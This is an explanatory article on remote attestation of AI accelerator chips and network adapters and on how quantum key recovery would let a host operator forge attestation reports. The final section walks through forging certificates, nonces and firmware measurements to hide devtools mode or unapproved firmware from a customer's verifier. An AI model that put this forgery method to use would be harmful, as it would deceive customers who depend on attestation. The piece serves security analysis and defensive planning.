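# Forged remote attestation from recovered AI chip identity keys

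## How a chip proves its identity and its firmware

Remote attestation lets a computer chip prove remotely which chip it is and what firmware and settings it runs. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls the chip. The chip produces a signed statement, the attestation report, and a verifier (a program, or the party running it) checks the report and decides whether to accept it. Companies that run AI models on chips in somebody else's data center can use attestation before they hand over anything valuable. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's guide to the field's terms, gives the example of a manufacturer that ships a machine-learning model in encrypted form and releases the decryption key only to devices that pass attestation.

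Many chips load only firmware signed by the manufacturer, a safeguard known as secure boot. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), a study of NVIDIA's H100 AI chip, explains that customers need more than this because signed firmware can still contain a flaw, the manufacturer may have since withdrawn it, and whoever controls the host machine can change the chip's security settings. Attestation lets the customer check for these problems.

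All of this depends on the secrecy of a number inside the chip, its private key. A large enough quantum computer could calculate the key from the certificates the chip hands out, and anyone who had the key could sign false reports.

### Keys, signatures and hashes

A digital signature scheme uses a pair of keys, which are large numbers or, in some schemes, points on a curve. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. The signer publishes the public key, which lets anybody check a signature but gives no practical way to make one. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that only the holder of the private key can sign, and that the security of the system depends on that key remaining secret. Everything below relies on this rule.

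Signers usually sign a hash of the message instead of the message itself. A hash function turns data of any length into a number of fixed length. Changing one letter of the input produces a very different output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output under the hash functions in current use. A signature on the hash therefore covers the entire message.

Attestation also uses hashes to identify firmware, because a hash of a few dozen bytes identifies a firmware image exactly. A hash of firmware or settings in an attestation report is called a measurement. The manufacturer publishes and signs the hashes that approved firmware should produce, which are called reference values. If a measurement matches a reference value, the verifier knows which firmware the report describes without seeing the firmware itself.

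### Certificates and chains

A public key alone does not identify its owner, so a certificate authority (CA) signs a certificate, a short document that contains the public key and a description of who or what holds the matching private key. To trust the certificate, the verifier needs the CA's public key, which comes in another certificate signed by the next authority up. This certificate chain ends at a root CA, which signs its own certificate.

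An AI chip's certificate chain runs from the manufacturer's root, through one or more intermediate authorities, to the device identity key, a long-lived key that belongs to one chip. The device identity key certifies an attestation key, which signs the reports. Gu and colleagues count five certificates in the H100's chain.

The chip's own certificate identifies it to a verifier. Birkholz and colleagues describe the certificate as a manufacturer's signature on a public key whose private half is known only inside the device's hardware. A verifier can check the signature, but it has to trust the manufacturer's claim that the private key exists nowhere else.

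### One attestation in order

1. The verifier picks a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses once, and sends it to the chip. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* has users generate a random value of 32 bytes, which leaves no realistic chance that the same value will ever come up twice.

2. The chip returns its certificates and a signed report. The requests follow an industry protocol called SPDM, and NVIDIA (2025) lists among the supported commands GET_CERTIFICATE, which fetches the certificates, and GET_MEASUREMENTS, which fetches the measurements. The report contains the nonce and the measurements, and the signature covers both. An H100 report holds 64 measurement records.

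3. The verifier checks the certificate chain. It first discards the root certificate that came with the others and puts its own stored copy in that place. Anyone can make a self-signed root, so a root that arrives from the machine under examination is worth nothing. The verifier then checks the signatures one after another, up to the root.

4. The verifier checks for revocation, which is an authority's published withdrawal of trust in a certificate. It asks an online service about each certificate in the chain. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a reference list of the fields in a verification result, the status can be good, revoked or unknown. This request has its own nonce, so that nobody can replay an old "good" after the manufacturer has revoked a certificate.

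5. The verifier checks the signature on the report, using the public key in the attestation certificate. It also checks that the firmware identifier in the certificate agrees with the report.

6. The verifier compares the nonce in the report with the one it sent.

7. The verifier checks the measurements. It reads from the report which driver and firmware versions the chip claims to run, and fetches the reference values for those versions. The file of reference values has a signature and a certificate chain too, and the verifier checks these before relying on the file. Then it compares every measurement with the permitted values. One mismatch is enough to conclude that the chip is not in the expected state.

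Implementations order these checks differently. The H100 verifier that Gu and colleagues describe, for example, finishes the certificate chain and revocation checks before it requests the report. The order does not change the outcome because every check must succeed.

The revocation check matters more because expiry dates offer little protection here. In a sample result that Intel (2026) publishes from its attestation service for two NVIDIA Blackwell chips, the chips' certificate chain expires on December 31, 9999. The certificates behind the reference values expire in 2027.

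Driver software on the host machine collects the certificates and the report and sends them to the verifier, which relies entirely on this data and does not physically examine the chip. The person who has to judge the result often sees even less. Intel's service, for example, normally forwards the chip's evidence to a verification service at NVIDIA and returns the answer in a signed token. The sample token lists fields such as "report signature verified" and "nonce match", each with the value "true", and one overall result, also "true".

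### Four separate conclusions

A successful attestation supports four statements about the chip. They are easy to confuse, and a forger may need only one of them to be false.

| What the verifier concludes | Checks that support it | If someone else has the private key |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware is genuine | The chain ends at the manufacturer's root, and no certificate in it is revoked | Any machine or program can sign under a genuine chip's certificate |
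| It is this particular unit | The report's signature leads back to the device identity key of one chip | Another machine can answer in that chip's name |
| It runs this firmware | The measurements equal the reference values, and the signature covers them | The signer can write the approved hashes into the report, whatever is running |
| The report is fresh | The signed nonce equals the one the verifier just sent | The signer can sign a new nonce as easily as the chip can |

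Some uses of attestation require identifying a particular unit, not just confirming that the hardware is genuine. Birkholz and colleagues note that a policy that treats all of a manufacturer's devices alike may suit some purposes, but a company deciding which laptops may join its network wants only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop of the same make. It therefore needs device-specific information, such as the device's public key. In Intel's sample, the two chips have the same model name and received the same nonce, but their long identification numbers differ.

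If the measurements match the reference values, the verifier can conclude that the firmware is a version the manufacturer approved, but not that this version is free of undiscovered flaws. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, which covers the company's networking products, describes NVIDIA as both the party that vouches for the devices and the supplier of the reference values, so the verifier has to trust NVIDIA for both.

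A matching nonce shows that the chip signed the report after the verifier chose the nonce, but the values in the report can be older. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device may take its measurements at startup, store them, and sign them only when a verifier requests them.

The entries in the right-hand column of the table all have the same cause. The checks establish that some holder of the private key signed this nonce and these measurements. To conclude that the chip signed them, the verifier must also assume that only the chip holds the key. Without that assumption, none of the four conclusions follows, even though every check still succeeds. Birkholz and colleagues call it vital to keep the signing key confidential, because whoever obtains it can forge the evidence. They mainly have in mind theft from the device or the factory, but a quantum computer would provide a way to obtain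 the key without either kind of theft.

### Why a public key determines its private key

A public key completely determines its private key. The private key stays secret because deriving it from the public key takes so much computation.

RSA is the older and simpler of the two common schemes. The signer chooses two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and multiplies them to get the modulus *n* = *pq*. The public key is *n* together with a small number *e*. The private key is a number *d*, which anyone who knows *p* and *q* can calculate from *e*. A computer can multiply two primes almost instantly, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from their product if it is large enough. The modulus in RSA-2048, a common size, has up to 617 decimal digits (Farkas 2026, *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*).

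The steps are easier to follow with a four-digit modulus. Let *p* = 61 and *q* = 53, so that *n* = 3233, and let *e* = 17. The first step in finding the private key *d* is to subtract 1 from each prime and multiply the results, which gives 60 × 52 = 3120. The key is a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 17 and divided by 3120. 2753 works, since 17 × 2753 = 46,801 = 15 × 3120 + 1. The calculation needs nothing from the signer except *n* and *e*, which are both public, so anyone who can factor 3233 into 61 and 53 can find the private key.

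Elliptic-curve signatures, the newer scheme, rest on a different problem with the same structure. An elliptic curve has a rule for adding two of its points to get a third. Everyone uses the same starting point *G*. The private key is a whole number *d*, and the public key is the point *Q* = *dG*, meaning *d* copies of *G* added together. On the toy curve *y*² = *x*³ + 2*x* + 2, with all arithmetic done modulo 17 and *G* = (5, 1), the multiples include 2*G* = (6, 3), 3*G* = (10, 6) and 7*G* = (0, 6). Someone who sees the public key (0, 6) can find *d* = 7 within a minute by listing the multiples of *G*. NVIDIA's networking chips use a standard curve called P-384, on which that list would have roughly 10¹¹⁵ entries, though exactly one *d* in the permitted range still fits each public key.

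In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently large quantum computer could break both schemes, as recounted in *Our estimate for factoring RSA-2048 with cat qubits* (2026) by Alice & Bob, a company that develops quantum computers. Shor's algorithm factors a number by finding how often a sequence repeats. For 3233, one such sequence is the remainders when the powers of 3 are divided by 3233, which begins 3, 9, 27 and starts over after 260 steps. Halfway through, at the 130th power, the remainder is 794. Its two neighbors are each a multiple of one factor of 3233, since 793 = 13 × 61 and 795 = 15 × 53. (Some starting numbers don't reveal the factors, and then one tries another.) A laptop can find the 260 by writing out the sequence. For a 617-digit modulus the sequence is far too long for that, and finding its period requires a quantum computer. A version of the same step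 recovers *d* from an elliptic-curve point.

Key recovery means computing a chip's private key from the public key in its certificate, without touching the chip. The certificate is easy to obtain because chips must provide it to verifiers. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the ConnectX-7 network adapter sends its complete certificate chain in reply to a GET_CERTIFICATE request.

Traditional encryption protects networks today, but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer would threaten it in the future, according to *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Standards bodies are planning for such a machine. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) identifies for NIST the vulnerable standards and their replacements. EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography*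 (2026) reports that RSA and elliptic-curve signatures are both vulnerable, and that the NSA drew attention to hardware roots of trust, the built-in foundations that a device's other security checks depend on. Owners may have to replace roots of trust that can't be upgraded.

### A forged signature, worked through

Suppose a chip has the public key *n* = 3233, *e* = 17, and that the hash of its attestation report is 2790. The chip signs by raising the hash to the power *d* and keeping the remainder after division by *n*:

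2790^2753 mod 3233 = 65

The signature is 65. The verifier calculates the hash of the report for itself, gets 2790, and then raises the signature to the public power 17. Repeated squaring makes this short. Modulo 3233, the square of 65 is 992, the fourth power is 1232, the eighth is 1547 and the sixteenth is 789. One more multiplication by 65 gives the seventeenth:

65^17 mod 3233 = 2790

The two values match, so the verifier accepts. If someone had altered the report in transit, its hash would have been different, say 2791, and the signature 65 would not have verified.

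Suppose a forger who has never been near the chip factors 3233. The forger computes 3120 and then 2753, as above, writes a report that will satisfy the verifier, and signs it. If the report's hash is 2790, the signature is 65, and the verifier's calculation again gives 2790. The forger can compute the signature for any other hash just as easily.

The verifier's equation uses only public numbers, so anyone could start from 65 and compute 2790 without the private key. To turn this into a forgery, they would have to find a report whose hash is 2790. Nobody can do that in practice with a real hash function, whose outputs are hundreds of bits long. Forging a signature on a report of one's own choosing requires the private key.

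Real RSA signatures use far larger numbers and add formatting, called padding, before the exponentiation, but the argument still holds. For a given public key, each value to be signed has exactly one valid signature, so the forger and the chip both get 65 when they sign 2790. This is true even if the forger finds a different private key. For example, the exponent 413 also works for this modulus and also turns 2790 into 65.

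Elliptic-curve signatures on the same message usually differ, because the signer uses a fresh secret number each time. A forger with the chip's key picks these numbers in the same way and produces a signature that the chip could equally well have produced. NIST also approves a deterministic variant, which calculates the number instead of drawing it at random, so the forger's signature would be identical to the chip's.

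NIST describes a digital signature as evidence that its recipient can show to a third party to establish who signed. Once someone else also has the private key, the signature can no longer establish that. A forged signature is mathematically valid, and examining it cannot reveal the forgery because a signature contains no trace of which machine computed it.

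## The keys behind an attestation and the cost of deriving them

Every certificate in a chain contains a public key, so someone with a large quantum computer could choose which of several private keys to recover. The keys sign different things and stay in use for different lengths of time. The computation needed to recover a key depends on its algorithm and length.

### The H100's five certificates

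Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, extracted the H100's certificates and attestation reports by intercepting calls inside NVIDIA's driver and verification software. From the top down, the chain consists of:

- the root certificate, which belongs to NVIDIA's root CA;
- the model certificate, which belongs to an intermediate CA and, as its name suggests, covers one model of chip;
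- the provisioner certificate, which belongs to the provisioning CA, the authority that signs the certificates of individual chips;
- the device identity certificate, which belongs to a single chip and contains the public half of its device identity key;
- the attestation certificate, which contains the public half of the chip's attestation key.

The private key behind each certificate signs the certificate below it, and the attestation key signs the reports.

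The GPU supplies only the two lowest certificates. The verifier gets the other three from NVIDIA's driver software, so a forger could collect the authorities' public keys without access to a chip. NVIDIA also runs a public website for its attestation certificates, NVIDIA Device Identity Services.

When NVIDIA makes each chip, it burns a different device identity key into fuses, circuit elements that can be written only once, so nobody can change the key afterwards. Drawing partly on NVIDIA's patents, Gu and colleagues conclude that only one security processor inside the GPU can read the key. This protects it from malicious software on the host machine, but not from key recovery.

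The chip derives the attestation key pair from a fused secret mixed with measurements of particular firmware. Updating that firmware therefore produces a new attestation key, which needs a new certificate signed with the device identity key.

### The chain behind the reference values

The certificate chain behind the H100's reference values ends at a separate root certificate used only for them. An attacker would need a chip's key to sign reports and a different key to sign reference values.

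NVIDIA's *API Documentation* includes a sample certificate for the service that reports whether certificates have been revoked. The issuer is an intermediate CA named "NVIDIA Reference Value L3 GH100 002" (GH100 is the silicon inside the H100). The certificate's key is on the curve P-384, and its three-year validity period ends on October 31, 2026. The issuer's signature consists of two 384-bit numbers, so the issuer's key must also be on a 384-bit curve. The verifier's conclusion also depends on the revocation service's key, which signs the response "good". In NVIDIA's sample, each response is valid for one day.

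Networking products have a similar arrangement. NVIDIA's *COSE Validation* describes a three-level chain for their reference values, with its own root and a sub-CA for particular products.

### Firmware hashes inside certificates

The ConnectX-8, a network adapter, has a longer certificate chain than the H100. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Certificates* numbers the certificates L1 to L6 from the top. L1 to L3 come with the device's firmware image. NVIDIA adds L4 during manufacture and stores it in write-protected memory. The adapter generates new L5 and L6 certificates each time it starts and keeps them in volatile memory. It signs measurements with the private key for L6.

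L5 and L6 also contain firmware hashes. The hash in L5 covers the hardware configuration and the first piece of firmware that an update can change. The hash in L6 covers the firmware that runs during normal operation. The verifier receives information about the firmware in both the certificates and the report, which are signed with different keys. Someone who recovered only the L6 key could sign any measurements in a report, but could not alter the hash in the L6 certificate, because the L5 key signs that certificate. NVIDIA says the newer ConnectX-9 has the same arrangement.

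This design follows DICE, an industry scheme in which, at each stage of startup, a chip derives a new key from a secret and a hash of the firmware it is about to run.

### Provisioning CAs at each factory

Some NVIDIA equipment attests through a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security chip on the circuit board. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) describes a four-level certificate chain for a switch tray, the part of a server rack that connects the GPUs. A root certificate authority (CA) shared by several products signs an intermediate CA for TPMs. NVIDIA keeps the intermediate CA at its headquarters and uses it to sign several provisioning CAs for each manufacturing facility. A provisioning CA then certifies each TPM's attestation key.

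NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* provides downloads of the equivalent certificates for another switch tray. Four provisioning-level certificates, numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17, are below one intermediate. Dividing production among several authorities limits how many chips depend on any one of them. Keeping an authority's private key in a guarded building protects it from thieves, but an attacker with a quantum computer would need only the downloadable certificate to derive the key.

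The TPM also contains an endorsement key, certified by the TPM's manufacturer rather than by NVIDIA. This key can only decrypt and is used to prove possession of the TPM. A forger who recovered keys from NVIDIA's chain would not obtain it.

### Algorithms and key sizes

Anyone who holds a certificate can read its algorithm and key size from it. NVIDIA's published examples consistently show elliptic-curve signatures (ECDSA) on P-384. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists five components that attest in its GB200 switch system, and all five sign with P-384. The networking chips also use P-384, as do the H100's sample certificate and its issuer. The H100's device chain probably uses the same curve throughout, and a verifier can check this from its five certificates.

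A customer who uses an H100 for confidential computing also has to check the host processor's attestation chain. Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's protection works only with a protected virtual machine on an AMD or Intel processor, which has its own attestation system. Their test machine combined H100s with AMD processors running SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for such virtual machines.

AMD's certificate chain has three levels. The root key and the intermediate key below it are 4096-bit RSA keys. The intermediate key signs a certificate for each processor's own key, an elliptic-curve key on P-384 that signs the attestation reports. The processor derives this key from a secret in the chip and the version numbers of its firmware, so the key changes when those versions change.

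Intel uses the smaller curve P-256 at every level for both SGX, its older technology for protecting programs, and TDX, its counterpart to SEV-SNP. The root CA certifies an intermediate CA, which certifies a key for each processor. That key certifies an attestation key, which Intel's software generates on the machine and uses to sign the reports.

| Key | Algorithm | What it signs | How long it lives | Where to get its public half |
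|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 root, model and provisioning CAs | ECDSA P-384 (expected) | The certificates below them, down to each chip's | No practical limit, if like the Blackwell sample that expires in 9999 | NVIDIA's driver |
| H100 device identity key | ECDSA P-384 (expected) | The chip's attestation certificate | Life of the chip | The chip's device identity certificate |
| H100 attestation key | ECDSA P-384 (expected) | Attestation reports | Until the measured firmware changes | The chip's attestation certificate |
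| H100 reference-value CA | ECDSA P-384 | Certificates for reference-value services | A few years | The chain supplied with its certificates |
| Revocation service key | ECDSA P-384 | "Good", "revoked" or "unknown" | Three years in the sample | NVIDIA's documentation |
| ConnectX-8 L4 key | ECDSA P-384 | The L5 certificate | Life of the adapter | The chain the adapter sends on request |
| ConnectX-8 L6 key | ECDSA P-384 | Measurements | Certificate lasts until the next restart | The chain the adapter sends on request |
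| AMD root and intermediate | RSA-4096 | The certificates below them | Decades | AMD's certificate service |
| AMD processor key | ECDSA P-384 | Attestation reports | Until firmware versions change | AMD's certificate service |
| Intel root and intermediate | ECDSA P-256 | The certificates below them | Years to decades | Intel's certificate service |
| Intel processor key | ECDSA P-256 | The endorsement of the attestation key | Until firmware security versions change | Its certificate, usually sent with the report |
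| Intel attestation key | ECDSA P-256 | Attestation reports | Until Intel's software generates another | The report |

### What it would take to recover a 256-bit key

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which make errors far too often for a long calculation. Error correction combines many of these physical qubits into one reliable logical qubit, so estimates usually give the number of each. The running time depends mainly on the number of Toffoli gates. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) describes these as resource-intensive elementary operations.

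Google published the fastest of the 2026 estimates in March. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) calculate that a machine with fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could recover a private key on secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses, in 18 or 23 minutes. The 18-minute version needs 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates, and the 23-minute version needs 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million gates. Both assume that about one physical operation in a thousand fails, that each qubit connects to four neighbors on a flat grid, and that the control electronics react within 10 microseconds. Adding 50 percent to that reaction time for overhead gives 15 microseconds per gate, or 17.5 minutes for 70 million gates.

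Google kept the circuits secret to avoid helping attackers, but published a cryptographic proof that they exist and work on nearly all inputs. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, June 2026) gives complete circuits that use about 1.5 percent more qubits and slightly fewer gates than Google's. The method is now public, but a quantum computer able to run it does not yet exist.

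Neutral-atom computers, which hold single atoms in place with laser light, would need far fewer qubits but much more time. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates 264 days for a 256-bit key with about 12,000 atoms, and 10 days with about 26,000. Atoms can move during the calculation, so error correction needs fewer qubits than on a fixed grid. The estimate assumes an error rate just under one in a thousand and one round of error checks per millisecond, though a recent experiment on a smaller system took several milliseconds per round. The 10-day version also assumes 130 Toffoli gates running in parallel. In Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*, Maria Violaris of Oxford Quantum Circuits says that the slowest and smallest design mostly combines features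 that laboratories have already demonstrated separately, while the 10-day design depends on future inventions.

IonQ, which builds trapped-ion quantum computers, followed in September with *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days*. Häner, Tripier and colleagues (2026) started from Schrottenloher's circuits and compiled them for IonQ's planned architecture. They estimate that each attempt would need 19,397 physical qubits and 25.7 days, with a 63 percent chance of success. A forger can check the result at once by multiplying the starting point *G* by the candidate key and comparing the product with the public key. If an attempt fails, the forger repeats it, so success takes about 41 days on average.

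Alice & Bob's October estimate is 61.8 minutes with 29,588 "cat qubits", as Farkas reports. A cat qubit consists of photons trapped in an oscillator, and its design strongly suppresses one of the two main kinds of error, so it needs less error correction. The low qubit count depends on that suppression, so comparing it directly with Google's 500,000 would be misleading.

Most public discussion of these figures concerns Bitcoin, where a thief has about ten minutes between when a payment reveals a public key and when the network records the payment. A forger of attestations has far longer, because the device identity key never changes and its certificate may not expire in any realistic period. Babbush and colleagues call attacks on keys that stay exposed for a long time "at-rest" attacks, and expect slower machines to be capable of them. A machine that takes 26 days, or even 264, would be fast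 enough to recover the identity key of a chip that somebody plans to use for years. Speed matters more if the forger wants the keys of many chips.

### From 256 bits to P-384 and RSA-4096

All four estimates are for 256-bit curves, and Google's and IonQ's are for secp256k1. Cain and colleagues describe their target as P-256 but use Google's gate counts. Arithmetic on secp256k1 takes unusually few gates because the curve's prime is very close to a power of two. Schrottenloher also gives circuits that work for any prime, which need almost 50% more gates. Deriving Intel's P-256 keys would therefore take somewhat more computation than these estimates.

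The main difference for P-384 is its longer key. Shor's algorithm for elliptic curves performs a series of point additions whose number grows in proportion to the key length. The gates in each addition grow roughly with the square of the length, so the total gate count grows roughly with the cube. A 384-bit key is 1.5 times as long as a 256-bit key, so it needs about 3.4 times as many gates, which raises Google's figure from 70 million to about 240 million. The number of logical qubits grows only in proportion to the key length, and Google's rule of thumb of 4.5 qubits per bit gives about 1,730.

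Direct estimates for 384-bit curves exist, though for different circuits. *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calculates 1,973 logical qubits, against 1,333 for a 256-bit curve. Its design uses fewer qubits than earlier published circuits but a large number of gates, roughly 976 times the cube of the key length, or about 55 billion for 384 bits. *Resource analysis of Shor's elliptic curve algorithm with an improved quantum adder* (2025), which allows only neighboring qubits on a flat grid to interact, gives 7,528 qubits and 4.2 billion Toffoli gates. The scaled Google figure has far fewer gates than either, which reflects how quickly the circuits improved in 2026.

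The table applies the factor of 3.4 to each machine. This is a rough guide, because a longer calculation also needs stronger error correction, and parallel designs scale somewhat differently. Each machine would need at least 50% more physical qubits.

| Estimate | Physical qubits for a 256-bit key | Time for a 256-bit key | Time scaled to P-384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues (superconducting) | Under 500,000 | 18 minutes | About 1 hour |
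| Alice & Bob (cat qubits) | 29,588 | 61.8 minutes | About 3.5 hours |
| Cain and colleagues (neutral atoms, fast version) | About 26,000 | 10 days | About 34 days |
| Häner and colleagues (trapped ions) | 19,397 | 25.7 days per attempt | About 87 days per attempt |

AMD's RSA-4096 authority keys are harder to recover. Aaronson explains in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits* that the resources Shor's algorithm needs depend mostly on key size. Elliptic-curve keys are short because they resist ordinary computers so well, but being short makes them likely to be broken by quantum computers before RSA keys are.

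The published RSA estimates are for RSA-2048, and they fell from 20 million qubits in 2019 to below one million in 2025. In February 2026, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) lowered the figure to about 100,000 superconducting qubits. An October revision reached 72,000 qubits and an expected 3.7 days, according to *Pinnacle Architecture*, an analysis on PostQuantum.com. The analysis stresses that the design requires long-distance connections between qubits and very fast error decoding. Alice & Bob's estimate is 22,593 cat qubits and 3.14 days.

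With standard arithmetic, doubling the length of an RSA modulus roughly doubles the number of logical qubits needed and multiplies the number of gates by eight. Alice & Bob's estimate of 3.14 days for RSA-2048 would become about 25 days for RSA-4096, compared with about 3.5 hours for a P-384 key on the same kind of machine.

### The distance from present machines

Quantum computers have broken only very small keys. According to a social-media post by mttaggart (2026), the records as of early March 2026 were a 22-bit RSA key and a 6-bit elliptic-curve key, the latter broken on a 133-qubit IBM machine. A 6-bit key has at most 64 possible values, few enough to try by hand, and a laptop can factor a 22-bit modulus instantly because one of its prime factors is at most 2,048.

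The hardware is somewhat closer to its target than these records suggest. Physics World reports that Google's best processor has 105 qubits, compared with the 500,000 in Google's estimate. Neutral-atom laboratories have run error-corrected operations on up to 500 qubits. They have also trapped 6,100 atoms in one array, about half the number that the 264-day design needs, but have not yet computed with that array. IonQ says it is on track to build a 10,000-qubit machine in 2027 and expects machines of the size described in its paper around 2028. IonQ sells both quantum computers and protection against them, so it has a commercial interest in predicting early dates.

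Google's researchers warn against expecting steady progress, because advances depend on overcoming particular obstacles to scaling. The size of the largest broken key is therefore a poor measure of the time left. Machines without effective error correction can break only toy keys, but once error correction works at scale, machines could progress to full-length keys with few intermediate records. Google has set a 2029 deadline for replacing its own vulnerable cryptography.

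### The root costs no more than the chip

A manufacturer's root key is much safer from an ordinary thief than a chip's key. The manufacturer can lock the root key in a vault, use it a few times a year and watch everyone who enters, while the chip sits in a data center that somebody else controls. Key recovery by a quantum computer removes this advantage because it derives the private key from the public key. Where the root and the chip use the same curve, each public key is one point on that curve, and the quantum computer runs the same calculation on either.

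For NVIDIA, this means that recovering a root or provisioning CA key would take the same hour, or the same 87 days, as recovering a single GPU's key. A provisioning CA key would be far more powerful, since it could certify chips that NVIDIA never made. The keys in Intel's chain would also be equally hard to recover at every level, and each would be easier than its NVIDIA counterpart because the curve is smaller. In AMD's chain, however, the scaled Alice & Bob figures put an authority key at 25 days, about 170 times as long as a processor key. That would hardly deter someone who wanted a key that lasts for decades.

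A forger who attacked individual chips' keys could save some work. According to Babbush and colleagues, half of the calculation depends only on the curve, so a machine can complete that half before it receives a public key. They also cite an earlier design that needs about 200 million Toffoli gates for a single key but only about 50 million per key when attacking several together. Even so, every chip would require new work. At one hour per key, a machine could recover fewer than 9,000 keys in a year of continuous operation, and at 87 days per attempt, about four. Recovering an authority's key takes one successful run, however many chips that authority has certified.

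### What key recovery does not reveal

Key recovery produces the private key that matches one public key. If the chip derived that private key from a fused secret, the secret remains unknown. Chips derive keys with hash functions or similar one-way functions, which lack the repeating pattern that Shor's algorithm exploits in RSA and elliptic curves. The best known quantum method for working backwards through a hash is Grover's algorithm, a general search that reduces the number of guesses to about its square root. A 256-bit secret would still take around 2¹²⁸ steps, far beyond any machine in these estimates.

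An H100 attestation key for one firmware version therefore cannot be used to derive the key for the next. After an update, the forger would have to obtain the new attestation certificate and run the quantum computer again. The same is true of AMD's processor keys. The forger can avoid this repetition, without needing the fused secret, by recovering the H100's device identity key and using it to sign a certificate for a new attestation key pair generated on any computer.

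The H100 stores its device identity key in fuses and does not derive it at startup. If the chip derives its attestation keys from that fused key, a forger who recovers it could in principle calculate them too, but not if the fuses hold a separate secret for that purpose. Gu and colleagues describe both a fused key and a fused secret but do not settle whether they are the same.

Someone who has only a chip's signing keys cannot decrypt traffic that the chip has already encrypted. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys that protect data moving between the processor and an H100, all derived from a master secret that the driver and the GPU negotiate for each session. If that negotiation uses an elliptic curve, as it commonly does in the SPDM protocol, a quantum computer could attack a recorded session directly. Each session would require a separate calculation, and having the chip's identity key would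 not shorten it.

The forger also needs the public key itself, not just a published hash of it, before key recovery can begin. Babbush and colleagues make this point about Bitcoin, where many addresses show only a hash until their owner first spends from them. A chip's public key is similarly protected while its certificate is unreleased, for instance when the chip is still in the manufacturer's warehouse. This protection ends with the first attestation, when the chip sends its certificate to whoever requested the attestation.

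## False firmware measurements signed with one chip's key

Someone who has recovered one chip's key can sign a report that describes the chip as running approved firmware with safe settings, whatever it is really running. The host machine's operator, or anyone who has broken into that machine, is best placed to use such a report, because the genuine report passes through the machine on its way to the verifier. NVIDIA designed its protection to defend against this kind of attacker. In the threat model Gu and colleagues describe, an attacker can read and change the traffic between the processor and the GPU, install different firmware on the GPU and interact with its configuration.

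Without a recovered key, a dishonest operator can only pass on the chip's own report, which reveals any mismatch between its measurements and the reference values. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* gives two possible reasons for a mismatch. The GPU may be in devtools mode, a setting for developers, or it may have an unsupported version of the driver or of the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. With the key, the operator could hide either condition by signing a report that contains false measurements.

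### The forged report and the verifier's checks

Suppose an operator has recovered an H100's device identity key and runs that GPU in devtools mode, while a customer expects the normal production mode. The operator no longer needs the quantum computer, because an ordinary laptop can sign any number of reports, each in a fraction of a second.

The operator generates a new attestation key pair on the laptop and signs a certificate for it with the recovered device identity key. When the customer's verifier requests an attestation, the operator's software answers instead of the GPU.

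The certificate chain passes because four of its five certificates are genuine and the fifth, the new attestation certificate, has a valid signature from the device identity key. The operator copied the device identity certificate from the GPU and the three above it from NVIDIA's driver. The verifier still replaces the root certificate with its own stored copy, but this only stops forgers who invent a root. The operator's chain leads to NVIDIA's real root.

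The revocation check passes as long as NVIDIA does not know that the key has been recovered. The computation that recovers the key happens away from the chip and leaves no trace on it, so NVIDIA has no reason to revoke the device's certificate, and its service returns "good". In the sequence that Gu and colleagues describe, the verifier starts these requests at the device identity certificate and works upward, so it never checks the new attestation certificate below. NVIDIA could hardly keep a complete list of genuine attestation certificates anyway, since each GPU signs its own and needs a new one whenever the measured firmware changes.

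The report's signature passes because the operator signed the report with the private key that matches the attestation certificate. NVIDIA's verifier also compares the firmware identifier in the certificate with the one in the report, and these match because the operator wrote both. The nonce matches too, because the operator copied it from the request into the report before signing.

To forge the measurements, the operator needs the hashes that approved firmware would produce, which NVIDIA publishes. According to NVIDIA's *RIM Introduction*, the company generates these reference values during its driver and VBIOS builds and distributes them from a central online repository. An Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) wiki page, *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*, shows that in April 2025 a single web request without a password returned the file for one firmware release of the ConnectX-7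 network adapter. The file contained a version number and four 64-byte hashes, which belong to four levels of boot firmware according to NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest*. For GPU files, NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* now tells users to include a key from an NVIDIA developer account in the request.

Tighter control over this repository would achieve little. Verifiers need the hashes to check reports, and any genuine chip with approved firmware includes the same hashes in its reports. The operator could start the GPU once in production mode, request a report and copy them.

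The operator also chooses which reference values the verifier uses, because the verifier reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report and fetches the files that match them. If the customer insists on a recent version, the operator writes one into the report and copies the hashes for it. One of NVIDIA's older verifiers also compares the versions in the report with those it reads from the system, so the operator would have to make them match.

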